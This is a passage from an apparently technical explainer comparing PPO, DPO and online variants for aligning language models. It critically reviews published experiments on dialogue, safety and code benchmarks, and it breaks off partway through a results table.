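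It also helps to record the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses during training, and the KL divergence from the reference policy measured on the model's own samples. Two DPO runs can reach the same loss with very different policies, as in the three-response example, and only measurements like these would reveal the difference.

No proof can rank PPO and DPO for every task, because Shi and colleagues have constructed some environments where PPO does better and others where DPO does. A proof can show that one method is better only by assuming something about the task or the model, such as that the true reward is simple or that the policy network is too small, and that assumption has to be tested empirically for dialogue and for code. Most of these proofs also compare exact optima, which real training runs may not reach, as happened when PPO fell short in the film-review experiment.

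## A direct comparison of PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, the source of the theorem against DPO, also reports a large set of training runs comparing the two methods. Shusheng Xu and eight colleagues trained Llama models with both methods on two dialogue datasets and two collections of programming problems. In the abstract published at ICML, a machine learning conference, they concluded that PPO can "surpass other alignment methods in all cases".

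*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on these experiments. It reprints one of the dialogue results and the three-response counterexample, and concludes that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in training. Whether the experiments can support such a broad conclusion depends on what each method had to learn from.

### The four testbeds

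| Testbed | Base model | What PPO learned from | What DPO learned from | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Llama 2 7B | Reward model trained on preference pairs | The preference pairs | OpenAssistant reward model, GPT-4 |
| SafeRLHF (dialogue) | Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B | Reward model trained on preference pairs | The preference pairs | Published helpfulness and harm models |
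| APPS (code) | Code Llama, 7B to 34B | Test results | Iterative DPO only: the model's own programs, labelled by tests | Problems solved within five attempts |
| CodeContests (code) | Code Llama 34B | Test results | Fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs | 10@1k |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues also used. APPS has 10,000 programming problems, half for training and half for testing, according to *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). CodeContests contains harder problems from programming competitions. Its measure, 10@1k, comes from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). The model generates 1,000 programs for each problem and submits ten, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of the ten passes the hidden tests.

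Xu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO on all four testbeds. This is a useful control because it trains on newly generated answers, as PPO does, but keeps DPO's loss.

The PPO runs used settings that the team had chosen in a separate ablation, including batches of 512 sequences. According to the slides from their ICML talk, one of these settings made the reference policy a moving average that slowly followed the model during training. The KL penalty therefore applied to distance from a recent version of the model, so the model could move further from the SFT model than it could have with a frozen reference. This gave the PPO runs a slightly different objective from DPO, apart from any differences in data.

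### Results on HH-RLHF

PPO's answers on HH-RLHF averaged 0.718 under a reward model released by the OpenAssistant project. Iterative DPO scored 0.678, plain DPO scored 0.611, and two other reward-free methods, RRHF and PRO, scored lower still. Iterative DPO uses the same loss as plain DPO but trains on fresh, labelled answers instead of fixed pairs, and this change closed about 63% of the gap between plain DPO and PPO. Most of PPO's advantage on this measure therefore seems to come from its training data. The remaining 0.040 could come from the loss, the critic, the moving reference policy or the number of answers each method saw.

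The OpenAssistant score may favour PPO unfairly, because it comes from a reward model and PPO is trained to maximise the score from another reward model. If the two models share a bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, PPO can gain points by exploiting it.

GPT-4 also compared PPO's and DPO's answers to 100 queries. PPO won 42, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. PPO won 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is a modest lead, and chance could matter with only 100 queries. Xu and colleagues added a human evaluation so that their dialogue results would not depend on GPT-4 alone.

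### Starting models and filters on SafeRLHF

The SafeRLHF data come from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate goals with separate scoring models. Its reward-based training reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds. Xu and colleagues scored their runs with the project's published models.

They studied DPO more closely on this dataset than on any other. Their first DPO run started from Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned on general instructions. For later runs they first fine-tuned Alpaca on the safe responses in the SafeRLHF data. They also removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe as well. In the table below, higher helpfulness, lower harmfulness and a higher safety rate are better.

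| Method | Starting model | Pairs removed | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alpaca | n/a | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | Alpaca | None | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO | Alpaca + safe responses | None | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| DPO | Alpaca + safe responses | Both unsafe | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| DPO | Alpaca + safe responses | Both unsafe, both safe | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
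| PPO | Alpaca | None | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO | Alpaca + safe responses | None | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Starting from plain Alpaca, DPO made the model somewhat safer but less helpful. The extra fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points and also improved its helpfulness. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller distribution shift, meaning a smaller mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model would write. Because DPO's reference policy is normally its starting model, the fine-tuning also gave DPO a reference policy better suited to the data. DPO still fell far short of PPO's 99.6% on the same pairs, so a poorly suited reference policy cannot be the only reason it did badly.

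Some of the 16.4 points may simply come from fine-tuning on safe responses, which teaches a model to give safe responses whatever DPO does afterwards.

Filtering out the pairs with two unsafe responses improved all three scores. On such pairs, DPO raises the probability of one unsafe response relative to the other, which is poor training if the goal is to avoid both. Also removing the pairs with two safe responses raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness by more than five points. Those pairs show which of two acceptable answers is better. According to the ICML slides, the filter removes some high-quality data.

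Filtering also changes how common each kind of pair is. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example where this can alter what DPO learns even when the pairs cover every response. So a filter may change DPO's result by removing bad labels or by changing the proportions, and we can't tell which from the safety rate alone.

Iterative DPO did much better on safety. After four rounds, its safety rate was 99.9% and its harmfulness score −11.07, about level with PPO. Its helpfulness was still low, at −2.96.

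### Comparing like with like

In the summary of SafeRLHF results, the DPO entry for Llama 1 is the run with both filters, which had a safety rate of 95.8% and helpfulness of −2.86. The PPO run in the summary did better on both measures, with 99.5% and 1.69. The DPO run with one filter had higher helpfulness than that PPO run, at 2.46, but a much lower safety rate of 80.8%. Choosing the safest DPO run is reasonable for a safety dataset, but it hides DPO's trade-off between safety and helpfulness and makes DPO look unable to be helpful here.

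The entries also differ in their starting models and data. PPO started from plain Alpaca and its reward model used all the pairs, while DPO started from the safer model and used filtered pairs. The table above allows two fairer comparisons, both on unfiltered data. From plain Alpaca, PPO beat DPO by 44.1 percentage points on safety and 5.88 points on helpfulness. From the safer model, PPO's leads were 27.8 percentage points and 6.09 points. The starting model and dataset cannot explain these large gaps.

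When Xu and colleagues also trained PPO on data passed through both filters, the ranking reversed and DPO did better on all three measures. This comparison is also flawed, because PPO started from plain Alpaca and DPO from the safer model. On unfiltered data, starting from the safer model raised PPO's helpfulness by 2.78 points, so some of DPO's lead may come from its starting model. Checking this would require a run of PPO on the filtered data from the safer model, which is missing.

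Filtering may hurt PPO by narrowing what the reward model learns. With both filters applied, every remaining pair has one safe and one unsafe response, so a reward model can fit the data by recognising safety and little else. The data contain no examples of a good safe answer beating a poor safe one. PPO then optimises hard against that narrow score. DPO trains on the same data but stays closer to its starting model, which had already learned from complete safe responses. Measuring how well the reward model trained on filtered data ranks pairs of safe responses would test this explanation.

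The claim that PPO wins "in all cases" is too strong for SafeRLHF. PPO won the headline comparison and both matched comparisons on the full data, but lost when both filters were applied.

The scoring models may also share biases with PPO's reward model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that the SafeRLHF project trained its published helpfulness and harm models on the SafeRLHF dataset. PPO's reward model was trained on that dataset too. If the labels contain a bias, such as treating any refusal as safe, both the reward model and the evaluators may learn it, and PPO would score well by following it. Iterative DPO would benefit in the same way, since a reward model labels its new pairs. Plain DPO learns from the same labels but does not search for responses that a reward model scores highly. This could explain part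 of the gap between plain DPO and the other two methods, although the 44-percentage-point gap in safety is probably too large to come from label bias alone.

### How distribution shift affects DPO

The SafeRLHF runs suggest that DPO does poorly when its training responses differ from the model's own. The loss helps explain why. Suppose another model wrote the preferred response in a style the model in training rarely uses, so that its log-probability under the reference policy is −60. DPO raises this to −40 and leaves the dispreferred response's log-probability unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied preference is $\sigma(0.1 \times 20) = \sigma(2) = 0.88$, so DPO has mostly learned the pair. Yet the model still has only a $4 \times 10^{-18}$ chance of producing the preferred response, and the responses it does produce have changed only as a side effect.

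Extra fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO helps by making the model more likely to generate them. Iterative DPO avoids the problem by training on responses the model itself generates. Xu and colleagues recommend both, along with careful labelling.

Experiments on code support the advice to use a model's own responses. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) had two code models, CodeQwen1.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, write eight programs for each problem in a set. They ran the programs against tests and kept one correct and one incorrect program per problem, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They then trained each model with DPO, once on its own pairs and once on the other model's.

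| Model and benchmark | Before DPO | Own pairs | Other model's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5, MBPP | 78.3% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5, HumanEval | 82.9% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | 74.3% | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 76.8% | 78.7% | 77.4% |

HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python problems. Each model scored higher with its own pairs than with the other model's pairs in every comparison. With the other model's pairs, DeepSeek-Coder ended up below its starting score on MBPP and on versions of both benchmarks with many more tests. Some of the differences are tiny. The gap between 78.7% and 77.4% on HumanEval is two of its 164 problems. Swapping the pairs also changes the tasks they cover as well as the writing style, because each model solves a different set of problems.

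A model's own responses are not always better than existing ones for DPO training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran DPO on three models, using either existing responses from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback or fresh responses from the model itself. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair, so the source of the labels could not explain any difference. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a dialogue benchmark.

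| Model | Before DPO | Existing responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on existing ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much and Phi-2 got worse. But after one round on existing responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses, compared with 3.0 from a second round on existing ones.

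Sun and colleagues suggest that training has two stages. In the first, a model needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and its own samples are too similar to teach it much. In the second, high-quality responses close to its own help more. The explanation fits their results, though they proposed it after seeing the pattern in these three models and then tested it on others. It also fits Xu and colleagues' advice to fine-tune on accepted answers first and use fresh answers later.

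*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of preferred responses has a dominant effect on DPO's results, while the quality of dispreferred responses can matter relatively little. In the online setting the paper studied, DPO effectively reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If this holds more widely, a weak model cannot gain much from its own samples, because even the best of them are poor. Training on existing responses from stronger models would then be worthwhile despite some distribution shift.

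A fair comparison could let each method use the data source that suits it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by treating distribution shift as a setting to tune, like a learning rate, with six options for each method. Some options use the dataset's responses, and others use responses the model wrote before training. DPO sometimes did better with random pairs of the model's own responses than with pairs of its best and worst, contrary to what many developers assume. Xu and colleagues tried several data sources for DPO on SafeRLHF, but they gave it far fewer options in their code experiments.

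### Results on code

The methods differed most on code. On CodeContests, plain DPO solved 0% of the test problems, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. On APPS, the 34-billion-parameter PPO model, given five attempts per problem, solved 44.4% of introductory, 18.0% of interview-level and 9.1% of competition-level problems, ahead of iterative DPO.

However, the methods received very different amounts of feedback. PPO trained for up to 16 epochs, or passes through the training problems, and received test results for new programs in each one. Plain and iterative DPO trained for only one epoch, plain DPO on a fixed set of pairs and iterative DPO on pairs drawn from five samples per problem. On the 5,000 training problems in APPS, PPO would generate at least 80,000 new programs over 16 epochs, compared with 25,000 for iterative DPO.

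The difference matters most on hard problems. DPO can learn from a problem only if the samples include both a correct program and an incorrect one. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, five samples include a correct program only 9.6% of the time, so DPO usually has no pair to train on. Sixteen attempts include a correct program 27.6% of the time, even if the model does not improve between attempts. PPO also learns from failures, because a failed program lowers the critic's prediction for that problem, which gives a later success a larger advantage.

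*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* sampled 20 programs per problem for a small set of LeetCode problems and paired them into ten comparisons, labelled by running the code. The team could easily have given iterative DPO a similar number of samples per problem on CodeContests, or fixed the total number of programs and test runs for both methods. Without such a control, the 19.2-point gap between iterative DPO and PPO combines the effects of the algorithm and of extra training samples.

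Using feedback over many epochs is arguably part of what makes PPO good, because an online method collects new data as it trains. A developer who cares only about the final model could reasonably choose PPO for this reason when tests take little compute to run. This does not show that the DPO loss is worse at learning from a given amount of feedback, and iterative DPO can also collect new data for as long as the developer likes.

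DPO's model scored 0% on CodeContests. It wrote about 165,000 programs for the 165 test problems, and none of those it submitted solved a problem. The model could solve some of these problems before DPO, so the drop to zero looks more like damage to the model than slow learning. One known way DPO can cause such damage is by lowering the probability of both responses in a pair while the margin between them grows. Human competitors' programs may also differ greatly from the model's own, which makes a large distribution shift likely.

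Xu and colleagues addressed some of these doubts with extra runs. They trained DPO with different values of $\beta$, because a value that suits dialogue may allow too much drift on other tasks, and their overall conclusion stayed the same. Iterative DPO is a stronger test because it removes the fixed dataset, and it still solved only 3.2% of the CodeContests problems. Neither set of runs gave DPO as many samples and epochs as PPO.

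According to the ICML slides, DPO "usually fails to tackle hard tasks like code generation". One failed recipe on one family of models is weak evidence for "usually". Miao and colleagues got modest gains from a single round of DPO with about 3,000 pairs, although on much easier problems.

### Small models and AlphaCode

PPO's lead on APPS also depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, a model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored slightly higher than the PPO model. PPO's extra sampling and testing did not improve the score at that size, possibly because a small model solves fewer problems and so receives fewer positive rewards to learn from. The claim that PPO beats other alignment methods can still hold if supervised fine-tuning does not count as one.

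Xu and colleagues claimed a state-of-the-art result on CodeContests by comparing their PPO model with AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's 2022 competitive programming system. With 1,000 samples per problem, the PPO model solved 22.4% of the test problems and AlphaCode's 41-billion-parameter model solved 16.4%. The test set has 165 problems, so the PPO model solved about ten more.

On the validation set, AlphaCode leads instead, solving 21.0% of problems against the PPO model's 19.7%, a difference of one or two problems out of 117. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* attributes the gap between AlphaCode's own validation and test results to different mixes of problems and some overfitting, since its developers had used the validation set to make choices. The test set therefore gives the fairer comparison, but the two results together make PPO's advantage less certain than its six-point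 test lead suggests.

The comparison also cannot show what PPO contributed, because the base models differ. Code Llama came out in 2023, over a year after AlphaCode, and was trained on different data. AlphaCode's training data predates the validation and test problems, so the model could not have seen them in training, but Code Llama could have seen discussions or solutions of those problems on the web. The PPO model's lead also applies to a budget of 1,000 samples, and AlphaCode improves with more, reaching 29.6% on the test set with 100,000 per problem.

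None of this affects the comparison between PPO and DPO on CodeContests, where both methods trained the same base model. The AlphaCode result is some evidence of how good Code Llama with PPO was in 2024, but it is very little help in choosing a training method.

### Recipes and methods

Xu and colleagues tested recipes, each combining a method with a dataset, a starting model, a number of samples and many settings. The evidence is strong for some recipes. With the full SafeRLHF dataset and the same starting model, their PPO recipe produced much safer and more helpful responses than a single run of offline DPO, at least according to the project's own scoring models. On code, training a 34-billion-parameter model with PPO for many epochs against test results worked far better than one epoch of DPO on a fixed set of programs. A developer choosing between exactly those options in 2024 had good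 reason to choose PPO.

The claim that "fundamental limitations" explain DPO's lower scores rests on the experiments, because the theorem does not settle the matter for softmax models. The experiments point to the data as much as to the loss. Better-matched starting data raised DPO's safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8%, and fresh answers raised it to 99.9%. On HH-RLHF, fresh answers closed more than half of the gap to PPO. If the DPO loss were the main obstacle, changing the data should have helped much less.

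Two results are harder to explain in this way. Iterative DPO remained less helpful than PPO on SafeRLHF, despite near-perfect safety, and it trailed far behind on CodeContests. A limitation in DPO's loss could cause both, for example because a pair records only which response is better, not by how much. PPO uses the size of the reward, so a safe and useful answer can earn more than a bare refusal. In DPO, either would count as the winner when paired with an unsafe response. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the unequal feedback could also explain the gap on CodeContests.

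The experiments do not justify the claim in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning is a necessary step. The paper attributes DPO's weakness to offline training, which uses no fresh responses, and names online DPO as a possible remedy. Xu and colleagues had tried a version of online DPO, which made up much of plain DPO's shortfall on dialogue without PPO's critic or clipped updates, although it needed a reward model to label the new pairs.

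## Experiments that change one factor at a time

Xu and colleagues' PPO and DPO runs differed in several ways, so their results cannot show which difference mattered most. A controlled experiment changes one part of the training and keeps the rest the same. For example, it might switch the algorithm but keep the labelled data, or keep the loss and change only the source of the responses.

Some parts of a method are hard to change on their own. DPO has no separate reward model to replace, and PPO's update relies on fresh samples, so it has no obvious offline version. Experimenters often use a substitute, such as a DPO-style loss that can run both online and offline. Parts can also interact, so if a better reward model helps only with certain prompts, the results of an experiment on reward models will depend on the prompts used.

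### The same labels with a different algorithm

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started their main runs from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2. They used five preference datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, while Chatbot Arena had only 20,465. On each dataset, they trained one model directly on the pairs with DPO. For a second model, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and then ran PPO on the same prompts. Both methods therefore had the same labelled data, but PPO also learned from responses it generated during training. PPO also took far longer. On UltraFeedback, it ran for three days, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

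The team tested every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the category scores. The table below gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
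| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| **Mean** | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets. Its mean lead was only 0.7 points, but Ivison and colleagues found it statistically significant (p < 0.05).

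The category means are less reliable. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, and on the other four datasets PPO scored 0.2 points below DPO on average. Training on Chatbot Arena reduced safety from 91.8 for the SFT model to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO, perhaps because the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. So PPO's safety lead mostly reflects a smaller loss on one unsuitable dataset. If we leave safety out, PPO falls 0.9 points behind DPO on Chatbot Arena, and its mean lead across the five datasets halves to about 0.35 points.

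Nectar has a similar effect on two other categories. Without it, PPO's lead in reasoning falls from 1.3 points to 0.3, and its deficit in truthfulness falls from 2.5 points to 1.1.

Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. The SFT model scored 45.1 on coding. On average, PPO raised this score by 1.3 points and DPO lowered it by 1.6, with most of DPO's drop on Nectar and StackExchange. More than half of PPO's lead in coding therefore comes from DPO's drop rather than PPO's improvement. These models learned from general preferences, not from running programs against tests, so the result is weak evidence about PPO with test-based rewards.

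PPO may have avoided damage on Chatbot Arena and Nectar simply by staying closer to the SFT model. It also gained less truthfulness than DPO on Nectar, which fits this explanation, but it gained more on UltraFeedback. Comparing each pair of models by their KL divergence from the SFT model would help settle the question.

### How large the algorithm's effect is

Ivison and colleagues also varied other parts of the same pipeline, which gives a sense of scale for the 0.7 points.

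| What changed | Algorithm | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset, worst to best of 14 | DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Rule for picking the preferred response in UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3 to 61.0 |
| Reward model size, 13B to 70B | PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Reward model's data, UltraFeedback to a mix of six datasets | PPO | 62.2 to 61.6 |
| Training prompts, UltraFeedback to a mix with more maths and code | PPO | 62.8 to 62.4 |

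The choice of dataset matters far more than the choice of algorithm. The two lowest scores came from two Chatbot Arena datasets, which had poor safety results. Without them, the scores still range over 4.8 points, about seven times PPO's mean lead. DPO with UltraFeedback scored 61.0, while PPO scored at most 58.7 with any of the other four datasets.

Even a small change in labelling can affect results as much as the choice of algorithm. Each response in UltraFeedback has an overall rating and ratings for separate aspects. Choosing the preferred response by its average aspect rating instead of its overall rating improved DPO by 0.7 points.

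Using a larger reward model helped much more when selecting responses than in PPO training. In the selection test, the team had the SFT model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This raised the average score by 5.8 points with the 13B reward model and 10.3 with the 70B. After PPO training, the 70B model's advantage over the 13B was only 0.6 points. Most of that came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The runs with the larger reward model also used a smaller KL penalty, so even this gain may not come from size alone.

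The effect of the training prompts depended on the reward model. Training with PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set raised the best model's test score from 46% to 62%, but this required a 70B reward model. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, the same prompts worked less well than UltraFeedback's general ones. Ordinary DPO cannot use prompts without labelled pairs, so PPO has an advantage when a developer cares about one task and has a strong reward model.

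Changing the prompts can also sharply lower a model's score. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of their study with Llama 3 8B. The SFT model scored 61.3, DPO 64.1, and PPO 65.8 with a 70B reward model. When they gave the same PPO setup the mixed prompts, it scored 58.9, below the SFT model, and its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change had lowered the Tülu 2 model's score by only 0.4 points. A team that had run only this version of PPO would have reported that DPO was better by 5.2 points. Oddly, the paper's text describes DPO as better than PPO on Llama 3, although its results show this only for the mixed-prompt run.

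Random variation may also be large compared with a 0.7-point lead. The paper gives PPO's average on UltraFeedback as 62.2 in one place and 61.7 in another, for what it describes as the same setup.

### Online and offline training with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ in their loss as well as in their data, so the results above cannot isolate the effect of fresh samples. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in loss. They used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. With $h(y)$ for a response's log-ratio to the reference policy, as before, the IPO loss for one pair is

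$$\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

IPO's loss is lowest when the gap between the two log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, even if only slightly. IPO works with any pair of responses, so it can train on a fixed dataset or on new samples from the model.

The team built a simulation in which they knew the true preferences. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human data and used it to relabel four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. For the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter model on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they trained a second preference model of the same size on those pairs and used it to label fresh responses. They evaluated the results with the golden model on 2,048 prompts.

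Online training outperformed offline training on all four datasets, by a wider margin on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. Both approaches started from the same labels, so the online runs had no extra information about the golden model's preferences. The team also tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, which gave the offline runs some advantage.

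### KL divergence as a budget

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline models that had moved equally far from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. A smaller $\beta$, a higher learning rate or longer training moves a model further, so a difference in final scores might only reflect a difference in distance. They recorded win rate and KL divergence at many checkpoints, following earlier work on reward models by Leo Gao and colleagues.

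KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from the SFT model, starting at zero. As the divergence grows, the win rate first rises, then falls because the model starts to exploit errors in the preference model or gaps in the dataset. This decline is called over-optimisation. If a researcher compared only final checkpoints, one method might be at its peak and the other well past it. In these experiments, online training generally had a higher win rate at equal KL divergence, and its peak was also higher.

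The budget does not include compute. Online training must generate responses and train a preference model, and two models at the same KL divergence can differ greatly in how much compute they took to produce.

KL divergence also does not measure the direction in which a model has moved. In the earlier three-response example, policy A gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.675 and $y_2$ a probability of 0.225, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.12. Swapping those two probabilities leaves the KL divergence the same but makes the policy favour the response that labellers usually reject. Matching models on KL divergence is therefore useful only alongside a good measure of quality.

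KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a model that writes longer answers can use up its KL budget faster, even if it changes each token's probabilities no more than a model that writes shorter ones. KL divergences are also not comparable between models of different sizes, because these start from different SFT models.

### Five explanations for the online advantage

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap.

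| Proposed reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of response | Train offline on the online run's data, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the finished online model | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| Offline models are worse at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Preference models rank better, but accuracy does not predict win rate |
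| The contrastive loss causes the gap | Fine-tune on the better response in each pair instead | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The model is too small | Use models with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

In the first and most informative test, the team saved every pair from an online run, along with its label. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because both start from the same weights and see the same data. Shuffling the pairs changes only when the model sees each prompt, response and label. On most of the datasets, the shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. The preference model's labels were identical, so they cannot explain the difference between the shuffled and online runs. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that samples can be slightly out of date.

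Shuffling also moves some poor responses from early in the online run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. The second test avoids this by using only good responses, and it failed too. But both responses in each pair came from the same finished model, which was far from the SFT model, so the test changed more than quality. In a further experiment, pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online model worked better than pairs from two later online models. Closeness to the model being trained seems to matter more than quality alone. This qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, since good responses may help only if they are close to what the model already produces.

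The third test measures how well models rank responses separately from how well they write them. Offline models learned to rank the fixed pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy. Online models were not trained to rank those pairs and stayed slightly below 50%, no better than chance, but they still wrote better responses. A researcher who evaluates DPO by the accuracy of its implicit reward could therefore pick the model that writes worse responses.

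In the fourth test, fine-tuning on only the better response worked about as well with shuffled online data as with online training. The order of the data mattered mainly with the contrastive loss, which also lowers the probability of the dispreferred response.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a reason. Let $\rho = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$. At the start of training $\rho$ is zero, and near that point the DPO loss is approximately

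$$\log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta\rho}{2} \;+\; \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the gap between the two responses, and the last term restrains it. If the responses come from the current model, the average gradient of $\rho^2$ is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the last term acts as a proper KL penalty. If they come from the SFT model, this holds only while the current model is close to the SFT model. Once the two models move apart, the term restrains the current model on old responses and can push probability towards unlabelled ones.

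In a small example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the gradient of the last term matched that of the KL penalty when $\beta$ was large, but could point in the opposite direction when $\beta$ was small. They propose giving more weight to pairs whose responses the current model is more likely to produce, and report that this reduces over-optimisation. A faulty penalty is probably not the whole cause, though, because Swamy and colleagues noted that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap.

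These experiments used small T5 models, with a preference model in place of people. The gap narrowed in the fifth test, so it is unclear how much of it would remain in a much larger model.

### When fresh samples help

Chatbot Arena was an exception in two of these tests. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason. It reports that fresh samples help most when the SFT model rarely produces the best responses. If the model already produces them often, an offline method can find them in its data.

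They showed this with tasks in which the true reward depends only on a response's length. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the ideal response was one the SFT model almost never wrote. In another, the best length was the average length in the dataset. The team ran PPO with 64 responses per gradient step but varied the number generated at a time from 64 to 256. With larger batches, later steps used older samples. PPO learned more slowly from older samples in the first task, but their age made little difference in the second. In a third task, shorter was again better, but the training pairs had very different lengths from the SFT model's responses, and fresh samples had an even clearer advantage.

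Tajwar and colleagues also studied the negative gradient, their term for an update that directly lowers the probability of a poor response. DPO applies this update to the dispreferred response, and PPO applies it to tokens with a negative advantage. Fine-tuning only on preferred responses does not use it. DPO clearly beat this fine-tuning when the best responses were rare, and the two were about equal when they were common. DPO also did better on two real preference datasets.

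Fresh samples and negative gradients worked best together. Tajwar and colleagues sampled several responses from the current model, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and applied the DPO loss. On the two tasks that rewarded short responses, this online DPO learned faster than PPO and reached a better result. Both methods used fresh samples and a reward model, so PPO's critic and clipped updates were not necessary for success. The researchers warn that online DPO will not always beat PPO. Length is also unusually simple to learn, and a critic might be more useful on a task with complicated rewards.

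Updates that lower a response's probability (negative updates) may also serve different purposes in different methods. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether earlier updates had moved the model towards responses from the end of training. In offline DPO, negative updates at first acted mainly as a restraint. Later they helped to steer the model's responses, but only to prompts unlike the training data. In PPO and GRPO, they mostly worked against the positive updates, and this opposition may keep the model exploring. An experiment that removes negative updates from both DPO and PPO may therefore remove a different function from each.

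### Online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied how often the copy of the model that generated responses received the latest weights. The copy kept its original weights in offline DPO, received new ones after every training step in online DPO, and received them after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO. They also ran GRPO fully online.

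All methods on a given task used the same source of rewards. For maths, a program checked the final answer. For dialogue, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored responses to real user prompts. Even the offline DPO runs used the model's own responses, labelled in the same way, so comparing offline with online DPO changes the age of the samples but not the source of the reward.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
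|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
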